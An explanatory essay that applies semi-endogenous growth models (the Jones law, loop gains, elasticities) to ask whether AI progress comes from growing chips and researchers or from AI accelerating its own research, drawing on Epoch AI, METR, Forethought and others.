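# Telling hardware-driven AI progress apart from AI-driven acceleration

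## Hardware, software and the growth model behind the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve mainly because companies train each generation with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. AI systems now help search for better algorithms, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes signs of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If the loop is weak, progress depends on how fast companies can add chips and people and slows when they stop, but a strong enough loop could keep progress speeding up even with a fixed supply of both.

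The record of AI capabilities fits either case. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines many tests into a single score for each model. It finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, and has climbed by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. We would expect a steady climb if companies kept enlarging their training runs and research teams at a steady pace, but also if AI were doing more and more of the research while some other source of progress was drying up. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that nobody can attribute a share of progress to AI's research without also estimating how much human research and training compute contributed. Capability scores also lag behind research, because a research gain affects them only once a company has built it into a model.

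### Computing power, algorithms and scores

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A large training run might take 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. *Research compute* is the computing power that a company uses for experiments, apart from the final training run. A company that trains fifty small models to compare fifty ways of mixing its training data is using research compute, and it uses training compute when it trains one large model on the winning mixture. Both run on the same chips, but training compute improves only one model, while research compute helps people find methods that make every later model cheaper or better.

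*Algorithmic efficiency*, written A, measures how little training compute a given capability requires. If a level of performance took 10^25 operations last year and takes half as many this year, A has doubled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. Epoch AI, using benchmark scores of leading models, estimates a factor of about six per year. As the gap between these figures illustrates, the value of A depends on which capability is used to measure it.

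The same quantity can be measured for other software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) follows the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 and measures how much less computing each new version needs to play as well as an older one. The saving rises gradually, with small fluctuations, then jumps in 2020, when the developers added neural networks.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company triples its training compute in a year when algorithmic efficiency doubles, its effective compute rises sixfold, and its new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods and six times last year's compute. This measure leaves out some things, such as spending on data, which *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, counts as a contributor to progress separate from algorithms and the scale of training.

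Most benchmarks cannot track AI capability for long, because leading models reach the top of a new one within years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together on one scale, so that even models with no test in common can be compared. The result is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. At 14 points a year, the best models gain the 20 points that separate those two in about seventeen months.

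METR uses a different measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so this is not how long GPT-5 works unattended. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

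The time horizon has grown exponentially, doubling about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which closely matches METR's estimate since 2023. Because of this relationship, growth that is linear on the ECI is exponential in the time horizon.

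### Solow, Romer and Jones

Economists faced a similar question long ago about income per person in the United States, which has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years. They wanted to know whether that growth generates itself or depends on something that keeps arriving from outside. Two of their terms are useful for AI. An *exogenous* input grows because of something outside the process under study, such as a chip supply that would grow anyway. An *endogenous* input's growth depends on the process itself, as when AI does the research that improves it.

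Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, a lecture note on growth theory, warns that the distinction between exogenous and endogenous growth has meaning only within a given framework, and that all growth is endogenous in a broad enough one. Chip supply, for example, looks exogenous in a study of a single AI laboratory, but less so in one that also considers where the money for new chip factories comes from.

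The modern discussion starts from a growth model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, in which output depends on machines, labour and the level of technology. Adding more machines per worker raises output by less and less, so lasting growth has to come from technology, which improves at a rate the modeller assumes. The model accounts for sustained growth in industrial countries, but *Exogenous and endogenous theories of economic growth*, a set of course notes, points out that it does not explain where technical progress comes from or why its pace might change. Anyone who extends a chart of AI progress by assuming that algorithms will keep improving sixfold a year is also treating the rate of technical progress as given. The assumption may turn out right, but forecasters can't use it to tell when that rate will change.

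Paul Romer's 1990 model explains progress from within the model, as the result of people producing ideas through research. Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) illustrates this with a spreadsheet. Giving a computer to each of a million workers takes a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. In the simplest version of Romer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a research workforce of constant size produces exponential growth forever, without any source of progress outside the model.

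The model runs into trouble when the number of researchers grows. Doubling it should double the growth rate, taking an economy from 2 percent growth to 4 percent. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth*, a short comparison of the main models, that if population grows exponentially and a fixed share of people do research, the growth rate itself should grow exponentially.

The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but the growth rate of output per person had not risen. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, took this as decisive against the prediction that more researchers would bring faster growth, and proposed a small change to Romer's model to fit the evidence. In Romer's equation, past discoveries raise the productivity of today's researchers in exact proportion to the stock of knowledge.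 Jones let the effect be weaker than that, or even negative.

Economists call the resulting model *semi-endogenous*. Growth is endogenous in that it comes from research carried out inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on quantities the model takes as given, above all the growth of the population from which researchers come. By Groth's more exact definition, growth is fully endogenous if it can continue without a growing outside factor to support it, and semi-endogenous if it needs one. Despite its name, Jones's version is not a half-measure, since it holds over a whole range of values of a key parameter, while Romer's holds at only one. With a value slightly below that one and a constant population, growth peters out; with a value slightly above it, output becomes infinite in finite time.

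### The Jones law

Applied to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency, the Jones law reads:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. R is *research effort*, the combined input of people, AI labour and research compute to the search for better algorithms. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. It is what economists call an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because many of the added researchers duplicate each other's work.

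The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder to find. At β = 0, they don't get harder to find. At β = 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort produces by 13 percent. At β = 1, each doubling cuts it in half, so a fixed effort adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking fraction of the total. Above 1, the absolute additions also shrink. Values between 0 and 1 often cause confusion because earlier discoveries still help researchers. The same team adds more each year in absolute terms, but not enough to keep the percentage growth from falling.

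Erdil and colleagues note that earlier models are special cases of this model. Setting both exponents to 0 makes the growth rate a constant that research effort cannot affect, which is Solow's assumption. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 gives Romer's equation.

What does steady growth require? If g_A is constant, then R^λ · A^(−β) must be constant too. Effort pushes this product up at λ times its own growth rate, g_R, and rising efficiency pulls it down at β times g_A. The product stays put only if λ · g_R = β · g_A, and so:

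g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

When β is above zero, the growth rate of efficiency in an economy or an industry moves toward this rate if it starts at a different one. If efficiency grows faster than this, difficulty grows faster than effort and g_A falls. If efficiency grows more slowly, effort grows faster than difficulty and g_A rises. Steadily growing effort therefore normally produces steady exponential growth in efficiency.

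The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to software research* and written r. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. It is also the number of doublings of A that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces. The two interpretations agree because when effort grows exponentially, its running total grows at the same rate. The value of r for AI software is disputed.

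Take a simple case. Research effort triples every year and r is 1, so algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. Then, in year 0, effort stops growing. Nobody loses a job and no experiment shuts down; effort merely stays at the level it has reached. With λ and β both equal to 1, this is what follows:

| Year | A if effort keeps tripling | A if effort stays at its year-0 level | Growth of A over the preceding year, with constant effort |
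|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 27 | 4.3 | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 243 | 6.5 | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 59,049 | 12.0 | 1.1-fold |

Efficiency keeps rising, but by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially. Groth gives the general formula for this kind of slowdown. In the notation used here, with constant effort and an initial growth rate g_0, efficiency after t years is (1 + β · g_0 · t)^(1/β) times its starting value.

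Many pairs of λ and β give r = 1 and the same steady growth, but the formula shows that this growth slows at very different speeds once effort stops growing. With both exponents at 1, the growth rate halves in about eleven months. With both at 0.2, halving takes four and a half years, and efficiency still rises 2.7-fold in the first year, only slightly less than the earlier tripling. Someone who watched only the efficiency figures in that year could easily miss that the inputs had stopped growing.

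The law also doesn't specify what makes R grow. Tripling research effort produces the same gain in A whether companies hired people and bought chips or AI systems took on more of the work. But the source affects later growth. If AI labour grows because A grows, part of the research effort is endogenous, and a strong enough feedback loop could keep growth accelerating even with every outside input held fixed.

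### The case of computer chips

The best-known test of these ideas concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is among the smoothest exponential trends in the history of technology. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of researchers needed to maintain that pace had grown to more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s.

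In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues add up the research spending of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Samsung and more than two dozen other makers of chips and chip-making equipment. They then divide by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. From 1971 to 2014 this number grew by about 6.8 percent a year, an 18-fold rise overall, while chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year. If proportional improvements had not been getting harder to find, the growth rate of chip density would also have risen 18-fold, but it did not rise. Putting the figures into the steady-growth formula, with λ set to 1, gives a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 5.

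A smooth exponential can therefore depend entirely on growing inputs. The chip density curve does not show the 18-fold growth in research effort behind it, and a reader who knew only the curve might well have concluded that progress in chip technology was self-sustaining. The Jones law implies that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, each doubling would have taken longer than the last.

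The size of the result depends on whose research is counted. Other industry-wide definitions in the working paper give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Taken at face value, the Intel figure would cut r for chips from about 5 to about 2.6. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem in young fields, where a narrow measure of inputs starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one. The problem applies fully to AI, which is a young field with a few fast-growing companies.

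Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling had to add 32 million times as much density as the first. On this view, it is unsurprising that the work took 25 times as many people, since each researcher was adding about a million times as much density as one in the early 1970s. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it, remarking that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection doesn't change the measurements. With β at 0.2, the Jones law already implies that researchers become far more productive in absolute terms while the percentage growth from a given effort falls.

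A deeper objection comes from rival growth models. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, describes a school of theorists who hold that a constant research effort can sustain exponential growth in any one product, and that extra researchers mostly spread out over a widening range of products. Bloom and colleagues studied single products to settle this, and found the same decline in research productivity in crop yields, medicine and most of the firms they examined. Trammell, citing later work by Aghion and colleagues, thinks these studies did not settle it, because entrepreneurs may drop a product that has become hard to improve and turn to a new one with more room for improvement. Trammell still guesses that most of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort comes from ideas getting harder to find. The objection is stronger against conclusions about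 whole economies than against the chip figures, since chips are a single product and the industry did need 18 times the effort to keep up the same pace.

The United States economy is a similar case, though its sources of growth were more varied. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) notes that American income per person, plotted on a logarithmic scale, appears to fluctuate around a steady path. Yet in the growth accounts that Jones published in 2021, population growth, the only source of permanent growth in the semi-endogenous model, explains only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of workers and resources, and a growing share of people in research. None of these can rise forever, and Jones concludes that growth could slow markedly as they level off. Jones lists machines that replace people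 in the production of ideas among the forces that might counteract this slowdown.

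## When AI's help with research feeds itself

AI can raise research effort in several ways, and people call nearly all of them *recursive self-improvement*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even where humans still do almost all the work and where the gains quickly fizzle out. Other writers, as Cunningham and colleagues note, reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, or stretch it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover much of what humans have ever invented. Computer chips would qualify, because better chips power better tools for designing chips, an example given by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

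A forecaster needs to know what would happen to progress if the supply of chips and people stopped growing. To answer that, they need to distinguish four things that "AI's help with research feeds itself" can mean: a one-off speed-up, help that grows only because hardware grows, a loop that amplifies outside growth, and an acceleration that sustains itself. All four follow the Jones law, g_A = R^λ · A^(−β), and differ only in what makes research effort R grow.

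### Speed-ups without a loop

Suppose a company gives its researchers an AI tool that doubles their research effort, and the tool never improves. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency jumps by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. It then falls back towards its old rate, because difficulty now grows faster than effort. If β is also 0.6 and efficiency had been tripling every year, half of the increase in the growth rate disappears within about nine months. Efficiency ends up permanently 2^r times as high as it would have been. Here that is twice as high, which puts the company about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule.

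Now suppose the company uses one unchanging AI model as a researcher and runs it on a stock of chips that triples every year. The number of AI researchers also triples every year, and they soon do most of the work. There is still no feedback, because the AI workforce grows from added chips rather than better algorithms. If the company stops buying chips, that workforce stops growing. A high share of research done by AI is therefore not evidence of a feedback loop.

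In practice, each new model benefits from both hardware and algorithms. If training compute triples and algorithmic efficiency doubles, algorithms account for 39 percent of the rise in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and hardware for 61 percent. If the new model is better at research than the old one, only the part of that improvement that came from algorithms belongs to a software feedback loop.

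### Loops that amplify

To put the feedback into the Jones law, write research effort as

R = X · A^s

X is *outside effort*, the part of research effort that doesn't depend on how good the algorithms are. It grows when companies hire people or add chips. The exponent s is the *AI feedback elasticity*, the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent. At s = 0 there is no feedback. At s = 0.5, doubling efficiency raises research effort by 41 percent. At s = 1, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which would happen if AI did all the research and twice the efficiency let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

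The law then becomes:

g_A = X^λ · A^(λs − β)

Feedback offsets some of the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Growth is steady when the push from outside effort, λ · g_X, equals the remaining drag, (β − λs) · g_A. Dividing through by β and using r = λ/β gives:

g_A = r · g_X / (1 − rs)

The product rs is the *loop gain*. One extra percent of research effort eventually raises efficiency by r percent, which raises research effort by another rs percent, which raises efficiency again, and so on. The total increase in research effort is 1 + rs + (rs)² + … percent, which adds up to 1/(1 − rs) percent as long as the loop gain is below 1.

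If r = 1, s = 0.5 and outside effort triples every year, efficiency would also triple every year without feedback. With a loop gain of 0.5, the growth rate doubles, so efficiency grows 9-fold a year. With a loop gain of 0.9, the growth rate would be ten times what it would be without feedback.

All of this growth still depends on outside effort. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and outside effort stops growing. Efficiency then rises 4.4-fold in the first year, 2.3-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third. The loop makes the slowdown gentler but doesn't prevent it.

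Such a loop can also look like a runaway process while it is starting up. If the feedback in this example switches on suddenly, the pace of progress climbs from 3-fold a year to 5.2-fold after one year and 7.2-fold after two, then levels off just below 9-fold. Someone who measured progress during those two years would see it accelerate throughout. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore defines a software-driven intelligence explosion by what happens in the long run with compute and human labour fixed. This definition excludes both a temporary rise in growth and a rise that settles at a constant rate.

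### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show what it takes for growth to keep speeding up with outside inputs fixed. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the work grows faster than the workforce. The first three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. In that case, any number of doublings, counted from the first, takes less than 8 months in total.

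The Jones law gives the same result in general form. With X fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λs − β), so it rises with A if λs is greater than β, or equivalently if the loop gain rs is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λs) times as long as the one before.

Let AI do all the research, so that s is 1, and set λ to 0.6. With β at 0.5, the loop gain is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the last. With β at 0.75, the loop gain is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11 percent longer. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the later ones go as follows:

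| Doubling of A | Months it takes with β = 0.5 | Months it takes with β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 3rd | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 5th | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 10th | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| 20th | 1.6 | 43.3 |

The two cases barely differ at first. One reaches its second doubling after 11.6 months and the other after 12.7, a gap that would be hard to detect in real data. But the first case reaches its tenth doubling after 45 months, and the second after 100.

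Progress can be fast at first even if the feedback loop fizzles. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and full automation has already cut the first doubling time to one month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Whether the loop gain is above 1 determines if progress speeds up or slows down, but it is a poor guide to how fast progress is in the first year.

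In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to about 90 months, after which efficiency in the model becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and treats the date as a sign that something the model leaves out must limit growth before then. One candidate is the *generation time*, the time each round of the loop takes. If every round takes at least a month, at most 90 rounds fit into 90 months. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite over that period, however large the gains per round.

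Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up while automation shortens each round, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Chan and colleagues report that training runs alone can currently take three months or more. In the table's accelerating case, doubling times would fall to about that length around the tenth doubling. To keep accelerating after that, developers would need shorter training runs, bigger gains from each one, or improvements that don't require a new run.

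### The premise missing from Good's argument

The idea that AI could improve itself explosively is much older than these models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers fills in the intermediate steps. In his version of the argument, if people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

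All of this could be true without any explosion. In the example with β at 0.75, AI does all the research and always finds a further improvement, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The argument therefore needs the premise that each improvement raises the ability to find further improvements by enough to outweigh their growing difficulty.

Chalmers does state such a premise. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), his argument assumes a *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design future generations of AI. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might allow only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would then design a better one, but if the gains kept halving, none would ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent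 than the machine that started the series.

*The Singularity May Be Near* quotes Walsh's objection that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. If so, s could be close to zero even for an AI that is excellent at most other work. The objection is weaker if AI systems are shown to do useful AI research, but they would still need to do enough of it to push the loop gain above 1.

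Chalmers separates Good's intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose researchers double computing speed every two years. Once the researchers are AIs running on those computers, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This corresponds to λ = 1, s = 1 and β = 0. With the β of about 0.2 found for computer chips, each doubling would still take only 57 percent as long as the one before. A more serious problem is that faster chips require more than faster researchers. Ord points out that chip progress has also required growing amounts of capital, and that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can manufacture a new generation.

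*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not supported the growth rates they assume. One of its main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. This undermines Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it can't rule one out on its own. In the example with β at 0.5, ideas also get harder to find, but the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the difficulty. Settling the question requires measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find and comparing that with the strength of the feedback.

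### Elasticities around a loop

To avoid the confusion over recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues define narrower terms. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. AI research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost, even if companies still employ people to do the work. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means AI progress accelerates without growth in exogenous inputs such as human labour and training compute. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

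Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion differently, as a dramatic acceleration driven by AI that compresses years of progress into months or less. An amplifying loop with a gain of 0.95 would make progress 20 times as fast as it would be without the loop. That could well be an explosion by this definition, but it wouldn't be one by Cunningham and colleagues' definition, and the loop would fade if companies stopped adding chips and people.

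Under the Jones law, self-sustaining acceleration makes A infinite at a finite date, as long as the exponents stay constant and the loop gain is above 1. Ord shows that this doesn't happen under every growth law. If the growth rate of A rises only in proportion to the logarithm of A, progress keeps accelerating forever but A is finite at every date.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether a loop sustains itself by drawing each variable as a point and each influence as an arrow whose strength is an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each path from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed at which it improves, then add the products for all the paths. If the total is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

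Suppose a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities by 2 percent, a 1 percent rise in capabilities raises research effort by 0.3 percent, and a 1 percent rise in effort speeds up progress by 0.6 percent. The path through AI then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36. There is also a direct path, because earlier discoveries affect how easily researchers make new ones. Its strength is 1 − β, or 0.5 if β is 0.5. The total is 0.86, which is below 1, so growth would fade without outside help. The loop gain, s × r, is also below 1, since s is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and r is 1.2, which gives 0.72.

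Because the elasticities multiply, a small one weakens the whole loop. For example, better algorithms may greatly improve scores on capability tests, but the loop will still be weak if those capabilities add little to research effort. The scale used to measure capabilities doesn't affect the loop's strength, because a scale that makes one elasticity larger makes the next one smaller by the same factor. From a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently below the threshold but strengthening.

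Crossing the threshold doesn't require AI to do all the research. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always need people, though the share of such tasks keeps shrinking. Better AI helps by taking over more tasks and by producing more per chip on the tasks it already performs. In the long run, s equals the weaker of these two effects, because AI research needs every kind of task and doing more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Growth can sustain itself if both effects are strong enough.

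### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

An AI that gets rapidly better at improving algorithms might improve much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help find better algorithms *narrow* capabilities, and those that raise economic output *broad* capabilities. Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

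Broad capabilities accelerate only if gains in efficiency keep carrying over to them. In the example with β at 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 7 percent with each doubling. If each doubling also weakened the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 10 percent, the growth rate of broad capabilities would fall by between 3 and 4 percent per doubling, even while efficiency approached a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, but they think narrow progress might spill over into broad capabilities, for example if AI discovered algorithms that learn from far less data.

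Some measures of capability can become infinite without AI becoming very intelligent. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task. METR's time horizon is similar. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of tasks METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

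Progress can also cross the threshold only temporarily, because the elasticities can change. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Even if the process needed no compute at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a *growth spurt*, which stalls unless AI also starts to speed up work on the other process. A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. Code that already achieves half of the best possible efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most, however many AI researchers work on it.

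World population shows that a period of acceleration can be misleading. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model which implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that advocates of an intelligence explosion must show that rapid growth would continue as intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who predicts machines vastly more intelligent than people, but crossing the threshold even temporarily could have large effects. In the example with β at 0.5, the first ten doublings take less than four years and make AI about a thousand times as efficient, even if the acceleration then stops.

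## When growth in computing power is itself caused by AI

The loop gain measures how much AI can contribute to its own progress when chips and people are counted as outside effort. But companies buy most AI chips because earlier AI systems succeeded, so some of that outside effort is another feedback from AI. Hardware and AI could then both drive progress at the same time.

### Better chips, more money and more factories

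The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Growth seems to be slowing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at about 3-fold in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity companies add each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the whole stock will eventually slow to that rate.

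Two trends account for most of this growth. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and AI chips deliver about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Together, these multiply new capacity by 2.2 each year, and spending accounts for two-thirds of that increase on a logarithmic scale. The growth beyond that may come from other buyers, or from chips taking a larger share of each budget.

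Of the sources of growth in computing power, better chips depend least on AI's success. Nordhaus (2017) calculates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. For most of that time, AI was a negligible market. Without AI's success, chip makers would still have improved processors for phones, games and ordinary servers, but they would have had less reason to design processors specifically for neural networks.

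AI's success can also increase spending on computing power. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter cite forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Not all of this money depends on the success of frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, needs chips for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and would have bought many of them even if chatbots had failed.

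Extra spending on AI adds computing power only if factories can make more chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Until then, some of the extra spending only raises prices. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two Korean companies make most of it. New factories built to relieve such shortages would be a result of AI's success, but they would open years later.

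### What a laboratory can change in a year

Whether chips are an exogenous input depends on whose chips they are and the length of the period being studied. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases for five years. The chips arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. If Anthropic finds a better algorithm halfway through, every chip becomes more useful, but the delivery schedule stays the same. Anyone studying the software loop within that year can reasonably treat these chips as exogenous.

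This only works up to a point, because a successful laboratory can take over chips that others already have. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company soon agreed to rent an entire data center from its competitor xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic had turned commercial success into computing power within months, but the deal did not increase the world's total computing power.

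The same thing happens more gradually when leading laboratories' computing power grows faster than the world's. OpenAI's grew about 4-fold in 2025 while the world's grew 3-fold, so OpenAI's share rose by a third. Such gains in share eventually run out. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two leading laboratories start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and keep growing at these rates. They hold about 80 percent within five years, after which they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

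Over a decade, almost everything about the supply of computing power can change. Companies will build chip factories and power stations if AI earns enough to pay for them, or if investors expect it to. So added chips could have caused half of one year's progress even if AI caused most of the growth in chips over the preceding ten years.

### Three loops through software and hardware

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve the inputs to AI development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, so that the same factories produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, and eventually do everything from mining raw materials to running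 the production lines. The table gives Forethought's estimates for each loop after full automation, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | About 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making a stock of new chips, many months | About 65% | 10^6-fold |
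| Chip production | Building factories, years | About 80% | 10^5-fold using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, but the odds improve down the table for a clear reason. New ideas get harder to find in both software and chip research. This is less of a problem for robots that can build every part of a robot factory, because twice as many robots can build twice as much. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, output more than doubles with each doubling of inputs, at least until resources become scarce.

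The loops most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest. A new algorithm can make better use of every chip already installed, but a new chip design affects only chips not yet made. Forethought also expects AI to automate software research first, because that research needs no physical work and AI companies can collect the training data themselves. Chip research requires physical experiments, and much of the skill passes from one specialist to another.

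Forethought considers it plausible that a burst of software progress could make AI about a thousand times as efficient and then fade, with a slow acceleration through chips following years later. Forecasters could easily conclude during the lull that the feedback had failed.

### Paying for chips with AI's earnings

More capable AI brings in more revenue, companies spend that revenue on more computing power, and the computing power makes AI more capable. This economic loop can work without AI doing any research. For example, a company could sell its models only to call centers and spend the proceeds on larger training runs.

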